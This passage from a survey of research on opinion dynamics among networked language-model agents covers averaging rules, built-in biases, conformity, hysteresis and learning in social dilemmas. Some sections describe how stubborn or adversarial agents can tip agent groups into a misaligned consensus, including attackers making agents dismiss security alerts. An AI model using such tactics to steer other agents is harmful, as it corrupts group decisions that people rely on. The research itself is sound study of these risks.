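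Another version lets the optimum depend on the population, because laws and institutions partly determine what works well in a society, and they follow what people already believe. If E moves towards the population's average values at a rate of 0.05 and the other settings keep their defaults, society changes at a third of the speed it would otherwise have, compared with half if assistants had no influence. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation, in which assistants hold users back and the users then hold back the institutions.

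### Where language models end up

These results assume that people average opinions. Researchers can test that assumption for language models by running the conversation and comparing it with the averaging rule. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, placed 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash in networks for 80 rounds. The agents discussed eight debatable topics, including Bitcoin, veganism and remote work. Prompts gave each agent an opening position and specified how much weight it should give its own view. A separate language model scored the messages.

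The agents usually agreed in the end. Across 315 runs, the standard deviation of their final opinions averaged 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the DeGroot rule predicted the opinion they settled on with a root-mean-square error of 0.32, and it picked the right category out of "for", "neutral" and "against" only 32 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing. The 32 per cent figure is less informative than it looks, because the average of 20 opinions drawn at random from the three categories is usually close to neutral. The rule therefore usually predicted "neutral", which was wrong whenever a group settled on "for" or "against".

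A better test used groups that started with a large majority on one side. Groups that began in favour of Bitcoin could end up against it, while groups that began against it tended to stay there. On veganism, groups drifted towards support instead. A group's final opinion therefore depended more on the topic than on its members' opening opinions.

The theory did predict the speed of agreement. In about 110 runs, the time disagreement took to halve closely followed the formula based on the second eigenvalue of the weights. One possible explanation for why the theory predicted the speed but not the final opinion is that all the agents share a weak pull towards an opinion built into the model. If network averaging alone multiplies disagreement by 0.9 a round, and each agent also moves 2 per cent of the way towards the built-in opinion each round, the halving time falls only from 6.6 rounds to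 5.5. After 80 rounds, however, the group's average has moved four fifths of the way to the built-in opinion.

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, estimated such a pull directly. They ran groups of 30 agents on models from three families (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3), which discussed climate change, vaccines and gun control over random networks. They then compared eight rules. The fullest was

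next opinion = a × own opinion + n × neighbours' average + f × first opinion + p × built-in opinion

where the four weights add up to 1 and like-minded neighbours can count for more. They fitted the weights on some runs and tested them on eight others for each combination of model and topic.

Including the built-in opinion reduced the error in the group's average opinion by 81 to 88 per cent for Llama and 56 to 66 per cent for Qwen. Gemma's reductions were in between, except on climate change, where the simpler rules were already accurate and the error rose slightly. The weight on the first opinion never exceeded 0.04, and giving more weight to like-minded neighbours changed the error by a few per cent at most.

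For Llama on climate change, the weights were 0.65 on the agent's own current opinion, 0.02 on its neighbours' opinions, 0.02 on its initial opinion and 0.31 on a built-in opinion of 0.68, where opinions range from −1 to 1. An agent that starts at −1, with neighbours who average 0, moves to about −0.46 in one step, almost entirely because of the built-in opinion. A group whose initial opinions average 0 moves towards about 0.63. Raising all the initial opinions by 0.5 would raise that end point by only about 0.03.

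Neighbours mattered more elsewhere, with weights of up to 0.17, but rules that ignored them had the lowest error in several cases. The built-in opinion also did little to explain the spread of opinions within a group, since it mainly affects the average.

The tiny weight on first opinions is surprising, because the prompts kept reminding agents of their assigned position. The built-in opinion may partly reflect the measuring method. Probine and colleagues scored each message by its similarity to one text for the position and one against it. If this method gave neutral messages a score of 0.3, the fit would show a bias even in an unbiased model. They acknowledge that the built-in opinion term combines the effects of training, prompts and measurement.

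Training can move the pull, which is stronger evidence that it comes from the model itself. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, studied conversations between two agents on 12 questions. Opinions quickly converged on a common point. When the researchers trained a model further on strongly opinionated statements, that point shifted accordingly. They also separated the model's default position from two other effects that can look like persuasion: a tendency to agree with whatever statement the prompt contains, and a pull towards the agent that speaks first.

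### Opinions that leave the opening range

If a built-in opinion lies outside the range of the opening opinions, no form of averaging can reach it. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, looked for such cases in medical diagnosis. Three agents in a ring each listed five likely diseases with probabilities, then revised their lists over five rounds after reading one neighbour's answer. In one run, the probability of the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, although no agent had started that high.

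The probability of the correct diagnosis rose more than 0.10 above the opening range in 77 per cent of runs with Llama-3.1-70B, 23 per cent with Qwen3-32B and 27 per cent with gpt-oss-20b. The difference between models depends on this threshold. With a threshold of 0.02, all three left the range in about three quarters of runs.

Leaving the range can be rational. For example, two independent tests that each raise the chance of a disease from 50 to 60 per cent together raise it to 69 per cent. But here copies of the same model read the same symptoms, so their agreement added little evidence. Llama, whose opinions moved the most, reached the correct diagnosis least often, in 43 per cent of runs compared with 57 per cent for the other two models.

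To explain these movements, Pokharel and Dantu give each agent a hidden anchor, an internal belief that keeps attracting its stated opinion:

next opinion = opinion + α × (neighbour − opinion) + β × (anchor − opinion)

With β = 0.34 and an anchor of 0.95, an agent at 0.60 whose neighbour is also at 0.60 moves to 0.72. Setting β to zero gives the DeGroot rule, and setting the anchor to the agent's first opinion gives the Friedkin-Johnsen rule. The anchor is hidden, so it has to be estimated from the conversation by system identification. The table shows the share of the variation in opinion changes that each rule explained, first in the runs used for fitting and then in unseen runs of the same cases. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means the rule did worse than always predicting the average change.

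| Model | Anchor, fitted runs | Anchor, unseen runs | DeGroot, unseen runs | Friedkin-Johnsen, unseen runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.61 | −0.94 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The anchor rule fitted all three models well but predicted unseen runs only for Llama. The anchor's estimated strength was about the same in each model, but its position differed, and for Llama it was typically 0.33 outside the opening range. Pokharel and Dantu describe the hidden anchor as close to a single-model phenomenon on this task, and they have not shown that it corresponds to anything inside the model. The averaging rules did little better, and neither explained more than 13 per cent of the variation in unseen runs.

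Conversations make it hard to separate a neighbour's influence from everything else in the prompt. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, therefore measured single exchanges, 73,080 of them, in eight models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each exchange gave an agent a prior belief in a factual claim and a peer's belief, in varying wording. The agent's new belief came from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible digits of its answer, which avoids random variation between answers. The weight on the peer is then

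weight = (new belief − old belief) / (peer's belief − old belief)

Averaging requires an agent to give its peer's belief a weight between 0 and 1. If an agent at 0.6 reads a peer at 0.4 and moves to 0.65, the weight is −0.25. Dhayalkar found such negative weights, as well as beliefs outside the range of the two inputs. Bounded confidence cannot account for these results, because it only reduces a distant peer's weight to zero. The wording of the peer's message also changed the weight, so the same network could produce different outcomes.

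In simulations with 10,000 agents that followed the measured rules, populations based on four of the eight models became confident in false claims. A small upward drift is enough to cause this. If each round adds 0.005 to the average belief, and this drift stays constant, a group that starts at 0.3 reaches certainty after 140 rounds. If the drift fades as beliefs approach a built-in opinion, as in Probine and colleagues' rule, the group stops at that opinion.

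Dhayalkar also reports that algebraic connectivity explained almost none of the variation in outcomes, and concludes that the classical theory fails. This result alone is not evidence against averaging, because DeGroot agents with symmetric weights end at the average of their initial opinions in any connected network, and connectivity affects only how fast they get there. The result is therefore compatible with Yazici and colleagues' finding that the network predicts the speed of agreement. The theory fails here because the average opinion drifted, when it should have stayed constant.

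### Why other studies found a good fit

Two studies reached more favourable conclusions. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five agents discuss an invented person, Noah, for 20 rounds. They judged the agents' opinions largely consistent with the Friedkin-Johnsen rule for four of five models, all except Mistral Large. The squared errors under the DeGroot rule added up to 0.0087 for DeepSeek V3 and 1.10 for Mistral Large. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) tested six models on multiple-choice questions, with one agent in each group instructed to defend a wrong answer. The Friedkin-Johnsen rule explained 85 to 98 per cent of the variation in opinions over ten rounds. When they fitted it only on the rounds up to the seventh, it explained 77 to 97 per cent of the variation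 in the last three.

The studies differ in ways that could account for much of the disagreement:

| Study | Topic | Who chose the opening opinions | Measure of opinion | What the rule had to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | An invented person | Researchers | Sentiment of the text | The rounds used for fitting |
| Abedini and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions | Agents, except the attacker | Stated probabilities | Later rounds of the same discussion |
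| Yazici and colleagues | Eight debatable topics | Researchers | Another model's score | The final opinion, from the opening ones |
| Probine and colleagues | Three political topics | Researchers | Similarity to texts for and against | New discussions |
| Pokharel and Dantu | Medical diagnosis | Agents | Stated probabilities | Changes in a new discussion |

He and colleagues chose Noah because a model should have no prior opinion of him. Their prompt also told agents to combine others' messages with their own previous opinions, which is close to telling them to average. Yazici and colleagues gave agents explicit weights, yet the groups still drifted on topics such as Bitcoin. This suggests the topic matters more than the instruction, and models may average when they have no prior opinion to return to. An experiment that changed only the topic could test this.

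When agents give their own first answers, as most did in Abedini and colleagues' study, those answers already reflect the model's built-in opinion. The Friedkin-Johnsen rule can then fit well whether agents are pulled towards their first opinion or towards the built-in one, because the two pulls have similar effects. Assigning the first opinions separates the two pulls, and when Probine and colleagues did this, the first opinion hardly mattered.

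The tests also differ in difficulty. He and colleagues estimated 20 free weights from 95 opinion updates per model and did not test those weights on new discussions. Pokharel and Dantu's results show that a good fit of this kind can be badly misleading. Abedini and colleagues did predict later rounds, but they note that discussions usually settle in fewer than ten rounds. Once opinions have settled, a forecast of no change could also score well. Pokharel and Dantu avoided this problem by scoring changes in opinion instead of the opinions themselves. On that measure, the Friedkin-Johnsen rule explained only 30 to 37 per cent of the variation, even in the runs used for fitting.

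A language model's opinion may persist between rounds only as text. The DeGroot rule assumes an internal state that carries over, but *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) reports that the influence between agents depended on the current prompt alone. If so, the estimated influence weights describe the model together with its prompt, and removing an agent's earlier messages from the prompt could change those weights completely.

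A designer who wants agents to average can do the arithmetic outside the language model. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents whose beliefs are stored as numbers and updated by exactly a Friedkin-Johnsen step. The language model only turns beliefs into messages, but every model tested distorted the beliefs in doing so. For example, Claude exaggerated negative positions, and Llama shifted all positions downwards.

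Whether such distortions matter depends on the update rule. Suppose each message overstates its sender's belief by 0.05 and each reader moves 0.3 of the way towards it. Without an anchor, the group's average rises by 0.015 every round. If agents are anchored, so that they also move a tenth of the way back to their first opinions each round, the average stops 0.3 × 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.15 above where it started. In the experiments, averaging populations likewise reached a confidently wrong consensus, while anchored ones stayed close to the intended result. The drawback of anchoring is that agents keep disagreeing.

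### Groups compared with agents left alone

Most of these studies observe only groups, so they cannot show how far the agents' opinions would have changed without contact. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) paired each group discussion with a solo run in which the same agents saw only their own earlier messages. The study used 25 agents with assigned roles and positions, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, four political topics and three kinds of network. Each discussion lasted ten rounds.

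When agents ran alone, the variance in their opinions fell by 44 per cent on average, nearly all of it in the first round after their opening statements. Without solo runs, researchers could have mistaken this drop for social influence. Variance fell further in groups, by 86 per cent when every agent read every other agent, 82 per cent in networks with two communities and 70 per cent in small-world networks, where most links are local. In 98 of 108 comparisons, the group ended with less variance than its solo counterpart. The fully connected agents had 24 neighbours each, compared with about six in the other networks, so the effect of the network's shape remains unclear.

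This loss matters when several models are supposed to check one another. A panel of 25 agents that all give the same answer provides little more information than one agent. Fadel and colleagues tried three prompting strategies to preserve disagreement, including hiding names and asking agents to consider the arguments in both orders. All three preserved some variance, but they mostly delayed the loss of half the original variance by about one round.

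In the group discussions, the agents' average distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78 on a scale where 1 is the maximum, while for solo agents it fell to 0.60. In 53 of the 108 discussions, every agent that held a position ended on the same side. Averaging should have brought the agents towards a compromise near the middle, because their opening positions were balanced around neutral.

A built-in opinion alone cannot explain this difference. In Probine and colleagues' rule, solo agents are also pulled toward their built-in opinions, and averaging over neighbours brings opinions closer together without making them more extreme. The model that scored the messages tended to rate them as more extreme than a human reader did, but it scored both conditions. The interaction probably amplified the opinions, perhaps through a tendency to join whichever side was already ahead.

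## Following the majority and getting stuck

De Marzo and colleagues measured how strongly language models tend to side with the majority. In their experiment, 50 agents running on the same model each supported one of two opposing opinions. At each step, the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of the other agents' opinions and asked which opinion it would support. The agent had no memory of its earlier choices, and the prompt offered no reward for agreeing with the others. They tested nine models on a hundred pairs of opinions, from gun control versus gun rights to cats versus dogs.

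Groups running on one of the models, Google's Gemma 3 27B, always settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly split. When 35 of the 50 agents started with biological sex classification, some groups returned to gender self-identification and others did not. When 45 did, nearly all groups stayed with biological sex classification. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, Gemma groups always returned to renewable energy, even if only a small minority started with it. Groups running on Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta, always returned to gender self-identification.

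### Conformity against bias

Two numbers describe almost all of these cases. As before, m is the group's opinion, which runs from −1 (everyone on one side) to 1 (everyone on the other). The probability that an agent picks the positive side is

½ × (1 + tanh[β × (m + h)])

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 through 0 to 1. Conformity, β, sets how steeply an agent reacts to the majority, and h is the model's built-in bias. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent facing an even split picks the side favoured by the bias 69 per cent of the time. If nine tenths of the others are on the opposite side (m = −0.8), it picks that favoured side only 8 per cent of the time.

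Physicists use the same formula in the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of the others while an outside field pulls all of them one way. The model shows when a group can stay on the side it does not favour.

The group stops changing, on average, when the choices agents make reproduce the opinion they see:

m = tanh[β × (m + h)]

For β = 2 and h = 0.2, this equation has three solutions: 0.98, −0.43 and −0.87. A group that starts above −0.43 moves to 0.98, and one that starts below it moves to −0.87. In a group of 50, −0.43 corresponds to about 36 agents on the disfavoured side. If more than that start there, the group ends with about 47 agents on that side, even though every agent in the group leans the other way.

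A stronger bias removes this trap. Picture the right-hand side of the equation as a curve and the left-hand side as a straight diagonal line. Each crossing is a solution. Raising h lifts the curve at every m, until its lower part only touches the diagonal and the two negative solutions merge. At that point, the curve and the line have the same slope. The slope of the line is 1 and the slope of the curve at a solution is β × (1 − m²), so

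m² = 1 − 1/β

With β = 2, this gives m = −0.707. Putting it back into the first equation requires 2 × (−0.707 + h) = −0.881, so h = 0.27. In general, the critical bias is

√(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β)) / β

where artanh reverses tanh. A population can stay stuck only if its bias is smaller than this. If β is 1 or less, the curve is never steeper than the line, so the population always returns to the favoured side.

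By this test, a group running on Gemma 3 27B could get stuck on more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues then checked the prediction on 20 random pairs per model, running each pair ten times with 95 per cent of agents initially holding the disfavoured opinion. The critical bias correctly separated the pairs that stayed stuck from those that recovered. It is less reliable for pairs near the boundary, because rewording the prompt changed β and h enough to move some pairs across it.

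Strictly speaking, only an infinitely large population can be stuck. In a finite one, a run of chance choices eventually carries the group past the dividing line. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, the formula implies that a stuck group of 50 takes about 150 updates per agent, on average, to get back to an even split. A group of 500 would take billions. De Marzo and colleagues also found that in larger groups conformity stays the same or rises slightly, while bias tends to weaken. Large groups therefore get stuck more easily and also take longer to escape.

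### Tipping points and hysteresis

An attacker could push a group into the trap by adding stubborn agents, which never change their opinion, and removing them later. Stubborn agents shift the average opinion that the regular agents see and respond to. In the example with β = 2 and h = 0.2, a group of 50 on its favoured side stays there until about 20 stubborn agents oppose it. It then flips, and after the stubborn agents leave, it settles at −0.87.

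Reversing the flip is much easier in this case because the bias helps, and three stubborn agents on the favoured side are enough. With no stubborn agents present, the group can be at 0.98 or at −0.87, depending on its history. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis, and the group shows it even though none of its members has any memory. The usual example is iron that stays magnetised after the magnet is gone.

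De Marzo and colleagues gradually changed the number of stubborn agents, from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back. The group switched sides at different points on the way out and on the way back, and across the models these points were close to the theory's predictions. In a separate test, 35 stubborn agents permanently shifted a group of 50 on gender self-identification, but on renewable energy, 225 stubborn agents shifted the group only while they were present.

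The abstract warns of "small numbers of adversarial agents", but 35 agents make up 41 per cent of a combined group of 85. That was probably more than necessary, since the same pair flipped in the gradual test, which never used more than 30. The paper also states that fewer than 10 per cent can suffice for opinion pairs deep inside the region where groups get stuck. Its own formula suggests otherwise:

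| Conformity β | Critical bias | Stubborn agents needed to tip an unbiased group of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 17 |

An attacker needs only a few agents to overturn a majority when conformity is weak. Stronger conformity puts a group deeper inside the region where it can get stuck, but it also makes the existing majority harder to dislodge, so the attacker needs more agents. A bias towards that majority raises the number further. The attacker may still not need many separate agents, because agents respond to the opinions they see, and a few accounts that post constantly can look like a crowd.

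De Marzo and colleagues judge misalignment against the side a group reaches when its opinions start evenly split. Nobody compared that side with what people want, and for many pairs, such as big and small government, people disagree about which side is right. They also describe the agents as individually aligned, but they estimate the agents' bias from choices the agents made while looking at others' opinions. The experiment does show that a group's position can depend more on its history than on its members' leanings.

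### When agents remember or see only a few others

The trap also depends on agents having no memory and seeing the whole group. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) changed both conditions. Twelve agents running on Llama 3.1 8B met in pairs and decided whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. Each remembered its last five encounters, and the prompt rewarded matching the partner. The researchers then replaced six agents with attackers that always dismissed the alert.

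After 5 or 30 rounds, Magistrali and Shani swapped the attackers for fresh agents, and the average behaviour returned close to its original level. This fits a population with a single resting point. As in De Marzo and colleagues' model, the condition for a single resting point is that the response to others' choices never has a slope above 1. Magistrali and Shani put the upper limit on the slope at 0.904, but their margin of error includes values above 1. In another test, they removed the attackers without replacing them. Every group left the state of sustained dismissal but later fell back into it at least once.

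They also predicted the effect of an attack from behaviour recorded before it. With two, four and five attackers, the predicted probabilities of dismissal were 0.60, 0.65 and 0.68, and the observed ones were 0.61, 0.66 and 0.68. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy to pass, because a constant guess of 0.65 would also have met the criterion set in advance.

It is too early to attribute the recovery to memory or pairwise contact. The groups that escaped the trap on gender self-identification used Llama 3.1 8B, which De Marzo and colleagues found to conform relatively weakly. Running a strongly conforming model through the pairwise task would help show whether the recovery was due to weak conformity instead.

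De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed agents on a grid where each saw only its four neighbours and answered "yes" or "no" when asked which state it would like to have. In all three small models tested, bias far outweighed conformity. At the lowest temperature setting, where answers are least random, Llama 3.1 8B would say "yes" about 94 per cent of the time even with four neighbours saying "no". In De Marzo and colleagues' terms, that is a conformity of 1.4 and a bias of 2, far above the critical bias of 0.11. Such a group agrees because its members have the same preference, and they would agree just as well without communicating. However, the question had no subject matter, so the result reflects a bias towards the word "yes" more than any opinion.

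### Conventions and committed minorities

In these models, bias is a fixed property of the agent. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) found that it can also arise from interaction. They had 24 agents meet in random pairs and choose a letter from a list of ten. Agents earned 100 points for matching and lost 50 for failing to match. They remembered their last five encounters and did not know they belonged to a larger group. With three of the four language models, the whole population was using the same letter by round 15.

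Some letters won more often than others, even when agents had no initial preference. To find out why, the researchers reduced the choice to Q and M. Llama 3.1 70B agents picked M 51 per cent of the time in their first encounter, which is indistinguishable from chance, but about 56 per cent of the time by their third. The bias came from how agents responded to failure. After playing Q and then M and failing to match both times, they played M again in 55 per cent of cases. After failing with M and then Q, they played Q again in only 15 per cent. Testing agents individually before they had any history would have missed this bias.

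The researchers next took populations that had already agreed on a letter and added committed agents that always played the other one. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 per cent, for the weaker letter with Llama 3 70B, to 67 per cent with Llama 2 70B. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent. Llama 3.1 70B populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. The critical mass for language models thus depends on the model and on which convention is in place. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites earlier simulations in which it also depended on how groups meet.

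Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, question whether these conventions emerged. When they showed the prompt to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move. The agents may have been reproducing textbook results from their training data. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that the models assumed they had a single partner. If every agent had stuck to its first successful letter, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the population would never have agreed.

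The results with committed minorities are the stronger part of the reply, because an agent following the textbook would keep to an established convention, yet these populations switched. Training data may still explain why agents try to match each other, but not which letter wins or how many agents it takes to replace it. The choice between Q and M carries no moral weight, and the agents earned points for agreeing, so the results do not show whether a committed minority could overturn a value that a model was trained to hold.

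### Diversity as a safeguard

One response to the risk that agreement can trap a group is to prevent agreement. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible and that people should instead cultivate competing AI systems with different goals, an approach they call "agentic neurodivergence". King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) compares this to a natural ecosystem, where no single member dominates and others can counterbalance one that becomes harmful.

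The impossibility claim rests on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A standard argument extends this to safety. Suppose a checker could tell whether any program will ever do harm. Take an arbitrary harmless program and add one harmful action at the end. The new program does harm only if the original stops, so the checker would also solve the halting problem.

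This rules out a universal checker, but it does not show that misalignment is inevitable in advanced systems, or that nobody can prove anything about a particular one. For example, a heating program might choose its output by a calculation too complex to predict, but if a final step reduces anything above 5 degrees to 5, engineers can prove that the output never exceeds 5 degrees. They can also restrict themselves to designs they can check.

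The same limits apply to the proposed remedy of having agents keep each other in check. If no procedure can predict what arbitrary agents will do, none can guarantee that this remedy will work. The paper also claims that it is undecidable whether agents' behaviour converges.

An earlier version, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), argues for diversity on different grounds. It argues that if agents are independent and have unrelated goals, the probability that all of them turn harmful at once falls exponentially with their number. If each of ten such agents has a 10 per cent chance of turning harmful, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. However, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent, so the benefit depends on whether the other agents can stop a harmful one.

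Independence is also hard to achieve. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a shared flaw makes every agent harmful, adding agents never brings the risk below 5 per cent. De Marzo and colleagues found that the biases of most of their models were positively correlated, especially within a model family, probably because the models share training data and methods. Agents that influence one another are not independent either, and the proposal relies on that influence to correct harmful agents.

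To test the idea, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues ran debates on ten ethical topics, such as euthanasia and the exploitation of the Earth, and analysed 1,029 comments. A human expert argued provocatively against human-centred values in the debates among commercial models, and two of the models played that role in the debates among open models. The commercial models rarely shifted, and their comments formed at most five clusters of meaning. The open models shifted often, and their comments formed more than 12 clusters.

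The paper concludes that open models make a more resilient ecosystem. But the two sets of debates differed in the number and type of provocateurs as well as in the models, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of openness. The measure of opinion change also combines the meaning, emotional tone and complexity of the text, so a change in an agent's writing style can count as a change of opinion. Most importantly, the study measured variety in the debates, and no agent had to prevent another from doing harm. Some open models often agreed with the provocateurs, one of which proposed extreme solutions such as government by AI, so being easy to influence can make an agent easier to lead astray as well as easier to correct.

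De Marzo and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of how much diversity prevents a group from conforming. Suppose conformity is 2, half the agents have a bias of 0.2 towards one side, and the other half have an equal bias towards the other. An even split is unstable, and about 97 per cent of the agents end up on one side, determined by chance. With opposite biases of 0.5, the two halves stay divided, and 88 per cent of each remain on the side they favour. Small differences between agents therefore disappear under pressure to conform, and models with correlated biases may not differ enough to prevent this.

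## Independent learners in social dilemmas

The opinion models mostly leave out rewards. In a social dilemma, agents learn from rewards that depend on one another's actions. An independent learner treats the other agents as part of its environment and does not model their learning. It repeats the actions that have brought it higher rewards. When several such agents learn at once, they form a dynamical system whose state is the set of probabilities that each agent takes each action.

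### How cooperation dies out

Let x be the probability that each of two identical agents cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. As before, cooperating earns 3x on average and defecting 1 + 4x. Suppose agents raise the probability of an action in proportion to how far it beats their average payoff:

change in x = x × (payoff of cooperating − average payoff)

Substituting the payoffs gives

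change in x = −x × (1 − x) × (1 + x)

Biologists call this the replicator equation, where x is the share of cooperators in a population and payoffs are reproductive success. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives an equation of the same form for actor-critic learners, in which one part of the program estimates the value of each action and another adjusts the probability of choosing it.

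The right-hand side is negative whenever x is between 0 and 1, so cooperation declines until it disappears. It falls from 90 to 10 per cent in about 3 units of time. Full cooperation is also a rest point, because agents that never defect never learn what defecting earns, but even the slightest experimentation with defection starts the decline.

Too little exploration can also produce cooperation by mistake. Geng and colleagues studied Q-learners, which estimate the value of each action and usually take the one with the higher estimate, but sometimes explore by acting at random. Their agents played the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator gives up c so that its partner gains b. With b = 2 and c = 1, two identical learners that explore less than 29 per cent of the time can end up cooperating in most rounds. Whenever they switch to defecting, both earn little, so their estimates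 for defection drop and they switch back. Each rarely defects while the other cooperates, so it underestimates what it would earn by doing so. If they explore more, they correct this estimate and stop cooperating.

### When the game repeats

Cooperation can be in an agent's interest if the game continues. Suppose an agent values a reward in the next round at γ times the same reward now, and its partner plays grim trigger, which means cooperating until the first defection and defecting for ever after. Steady cooperation is worth 3 + 3γ + 3γ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − γ). Defecting is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when

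3 ≥ 5 × (1 − γ) + γ

which means γ ≥ 0.5. At 0.5 both choices are worth 6, and at 0.9 cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. Tit for tat needed two thirds in the earlier example because it allows a defector to make peace and then defect again.

Learners may still never reach this equilibrium, since two agents that always defect are in equilibrium too. Suppose γ is 0.6 and each agent chooses grim trigger with probability x and constant defection otherwise. Against grim trigger, playing grim trigger earns 7.5 in total and defecting earns 6.5. Against a defector, grim trigger earns 1.5 and defecting earns 2.5. The replicator equation becomes

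change in x = x × (1 − x) × (2x − 1)

When the discount factor γ is 0.6, agents whose initial level of cooperation is above one half learn to cooperate, and those that start below it learn to defect. In general, the dividing line is (1 − γ)/(3γ − 1), so more patient agents can learn to cooperate from a lower starting level. The line is 6 per cent at γ = 0.9, but at the threshold of γ = 0.5, agents would have to start out fully cooperative.

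### Which cooperative policies survive learning

Geng and colleagues ask which cooperative policies are stable for learners. To pass their test, a policy must prescribe the best action after every possible history, including histories that arise only by accident.

Tit for tat fails this test. If one of two agents playing it defects by accident and the other retaliates, they take turns exploiting each other, and the retaliator's return is 5/(1 − γ²). Forgiving the defection restores cooperation and gives a return of 3/(1 − γ), which is higher whenever γ exceeds two thirds. An agent patient enough to be deterred from defecting therefore also does better by forgiving than by retaliating, so a learner drifts towards cooperating unconditionally.

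Win-stay, lose-shift does better. An agent following it cooperates if both agents did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise, so a single defection leads to one round of mutual defection and then a return to cooperation. The table gives the conditions that Geng and colleagues derive for rare exploration, with thresholds for the payoffs in their simulations.

| Setting | Cooperative policy | Condition for stability | Example |
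|---|---|---|---|
| Same partner every round | Grim trigger | γ > c/b | b = 5, c = 1: γ > 0.2 |
| Same partner every round | Win-stay, lose-shift | γ > c/(b − c) | b = 5, c = 1: γ > 0.25 |
| Changing partners, whose reputation an agent sees with probability q | Cooperate with partners in good standing | γ × q > c/b | q = 0.9: γ > 0.22 |
| Defection lowers the benefit from b to b′ until both cooperate | Always cooperate | γ > c/(b − b′) | b = 5, b′ = 2: γ > 0.33 |

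The thresholds depend on the payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting against win-stay, lose-shift earns 5 and then 1 before cooperation resumes, while cooperating earns 3 and 3. The immediate gain of 2 outweighs the loss of 2 in the next round for any γ below 1, so win-stay, lose-shift is never stable with these payoffs.

More patience can make grim trigger unstable. With b = 5, c = 1 and random actions 1 per cent of the time, it is stable only for γ between about 0.20 and 0.985. Above 0.985, an agent in the punishment phase does better to keep cooperating, because its partner may cooperate by accident and restart mutual cooperation.

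Constant defection also passes the test in the repeated game, whatever the value of γ. In the simulations, learners that started out defecting nevertheless reached win-stay, lose-shift. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the small batches of experience that agents update from, since a batch that is unrepresentative by chance can push them out of defection. In a simpler game with two equilibria, they show that the rate of such escapes falls exponentially with batch size, so agents that learn from more data at a time take longer to escape.

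### Why learners may circle

These conditions concern points where learning would stop, but learners may never settle at one. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, in which each step changes an agent's parameters in the direction that most reduces its loss (a reward with the sign reversed). Small enough steps reduce a single loss, but when two agents learn together, each agent's step also changes the gradient the other follows.

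Take a firm that cheats and an inspector. Let x be the amount of cheating above its equilibrium level and y the amount of inspection above its own. The firm's loss is xy and the inspector's is −xy, so the firm cheats less when inspection is high, and the inspector inspects more when cheating is high. With a step size of 0.1:

next x = x − 0.1 × y

next y = y + 0.1 × x

From (1, 0) the pair moves to (1, 0.1), then (0.99, 0.2). After about 63 steps it has circled the equilibrium once and is 37 per cent further from it than at the start. With infinitely small steps it would circle for ever at the same distance.

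*The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) splits the dynamics of any such game into two parts. Suppose the first agent controls x and the second controls y, where a is the effect of y on the first agent's slope and b is the effect of x on the second agent's. The shared part of their interaction is (a + b)/2, and the rotating part is (a − b)/2. For the firm and the inspector, a is 1 and b is −1, so the interaction is pure rotation. If the rotating part is zero, the agents move as if they were all descending one common function, called a potential, and they settle.

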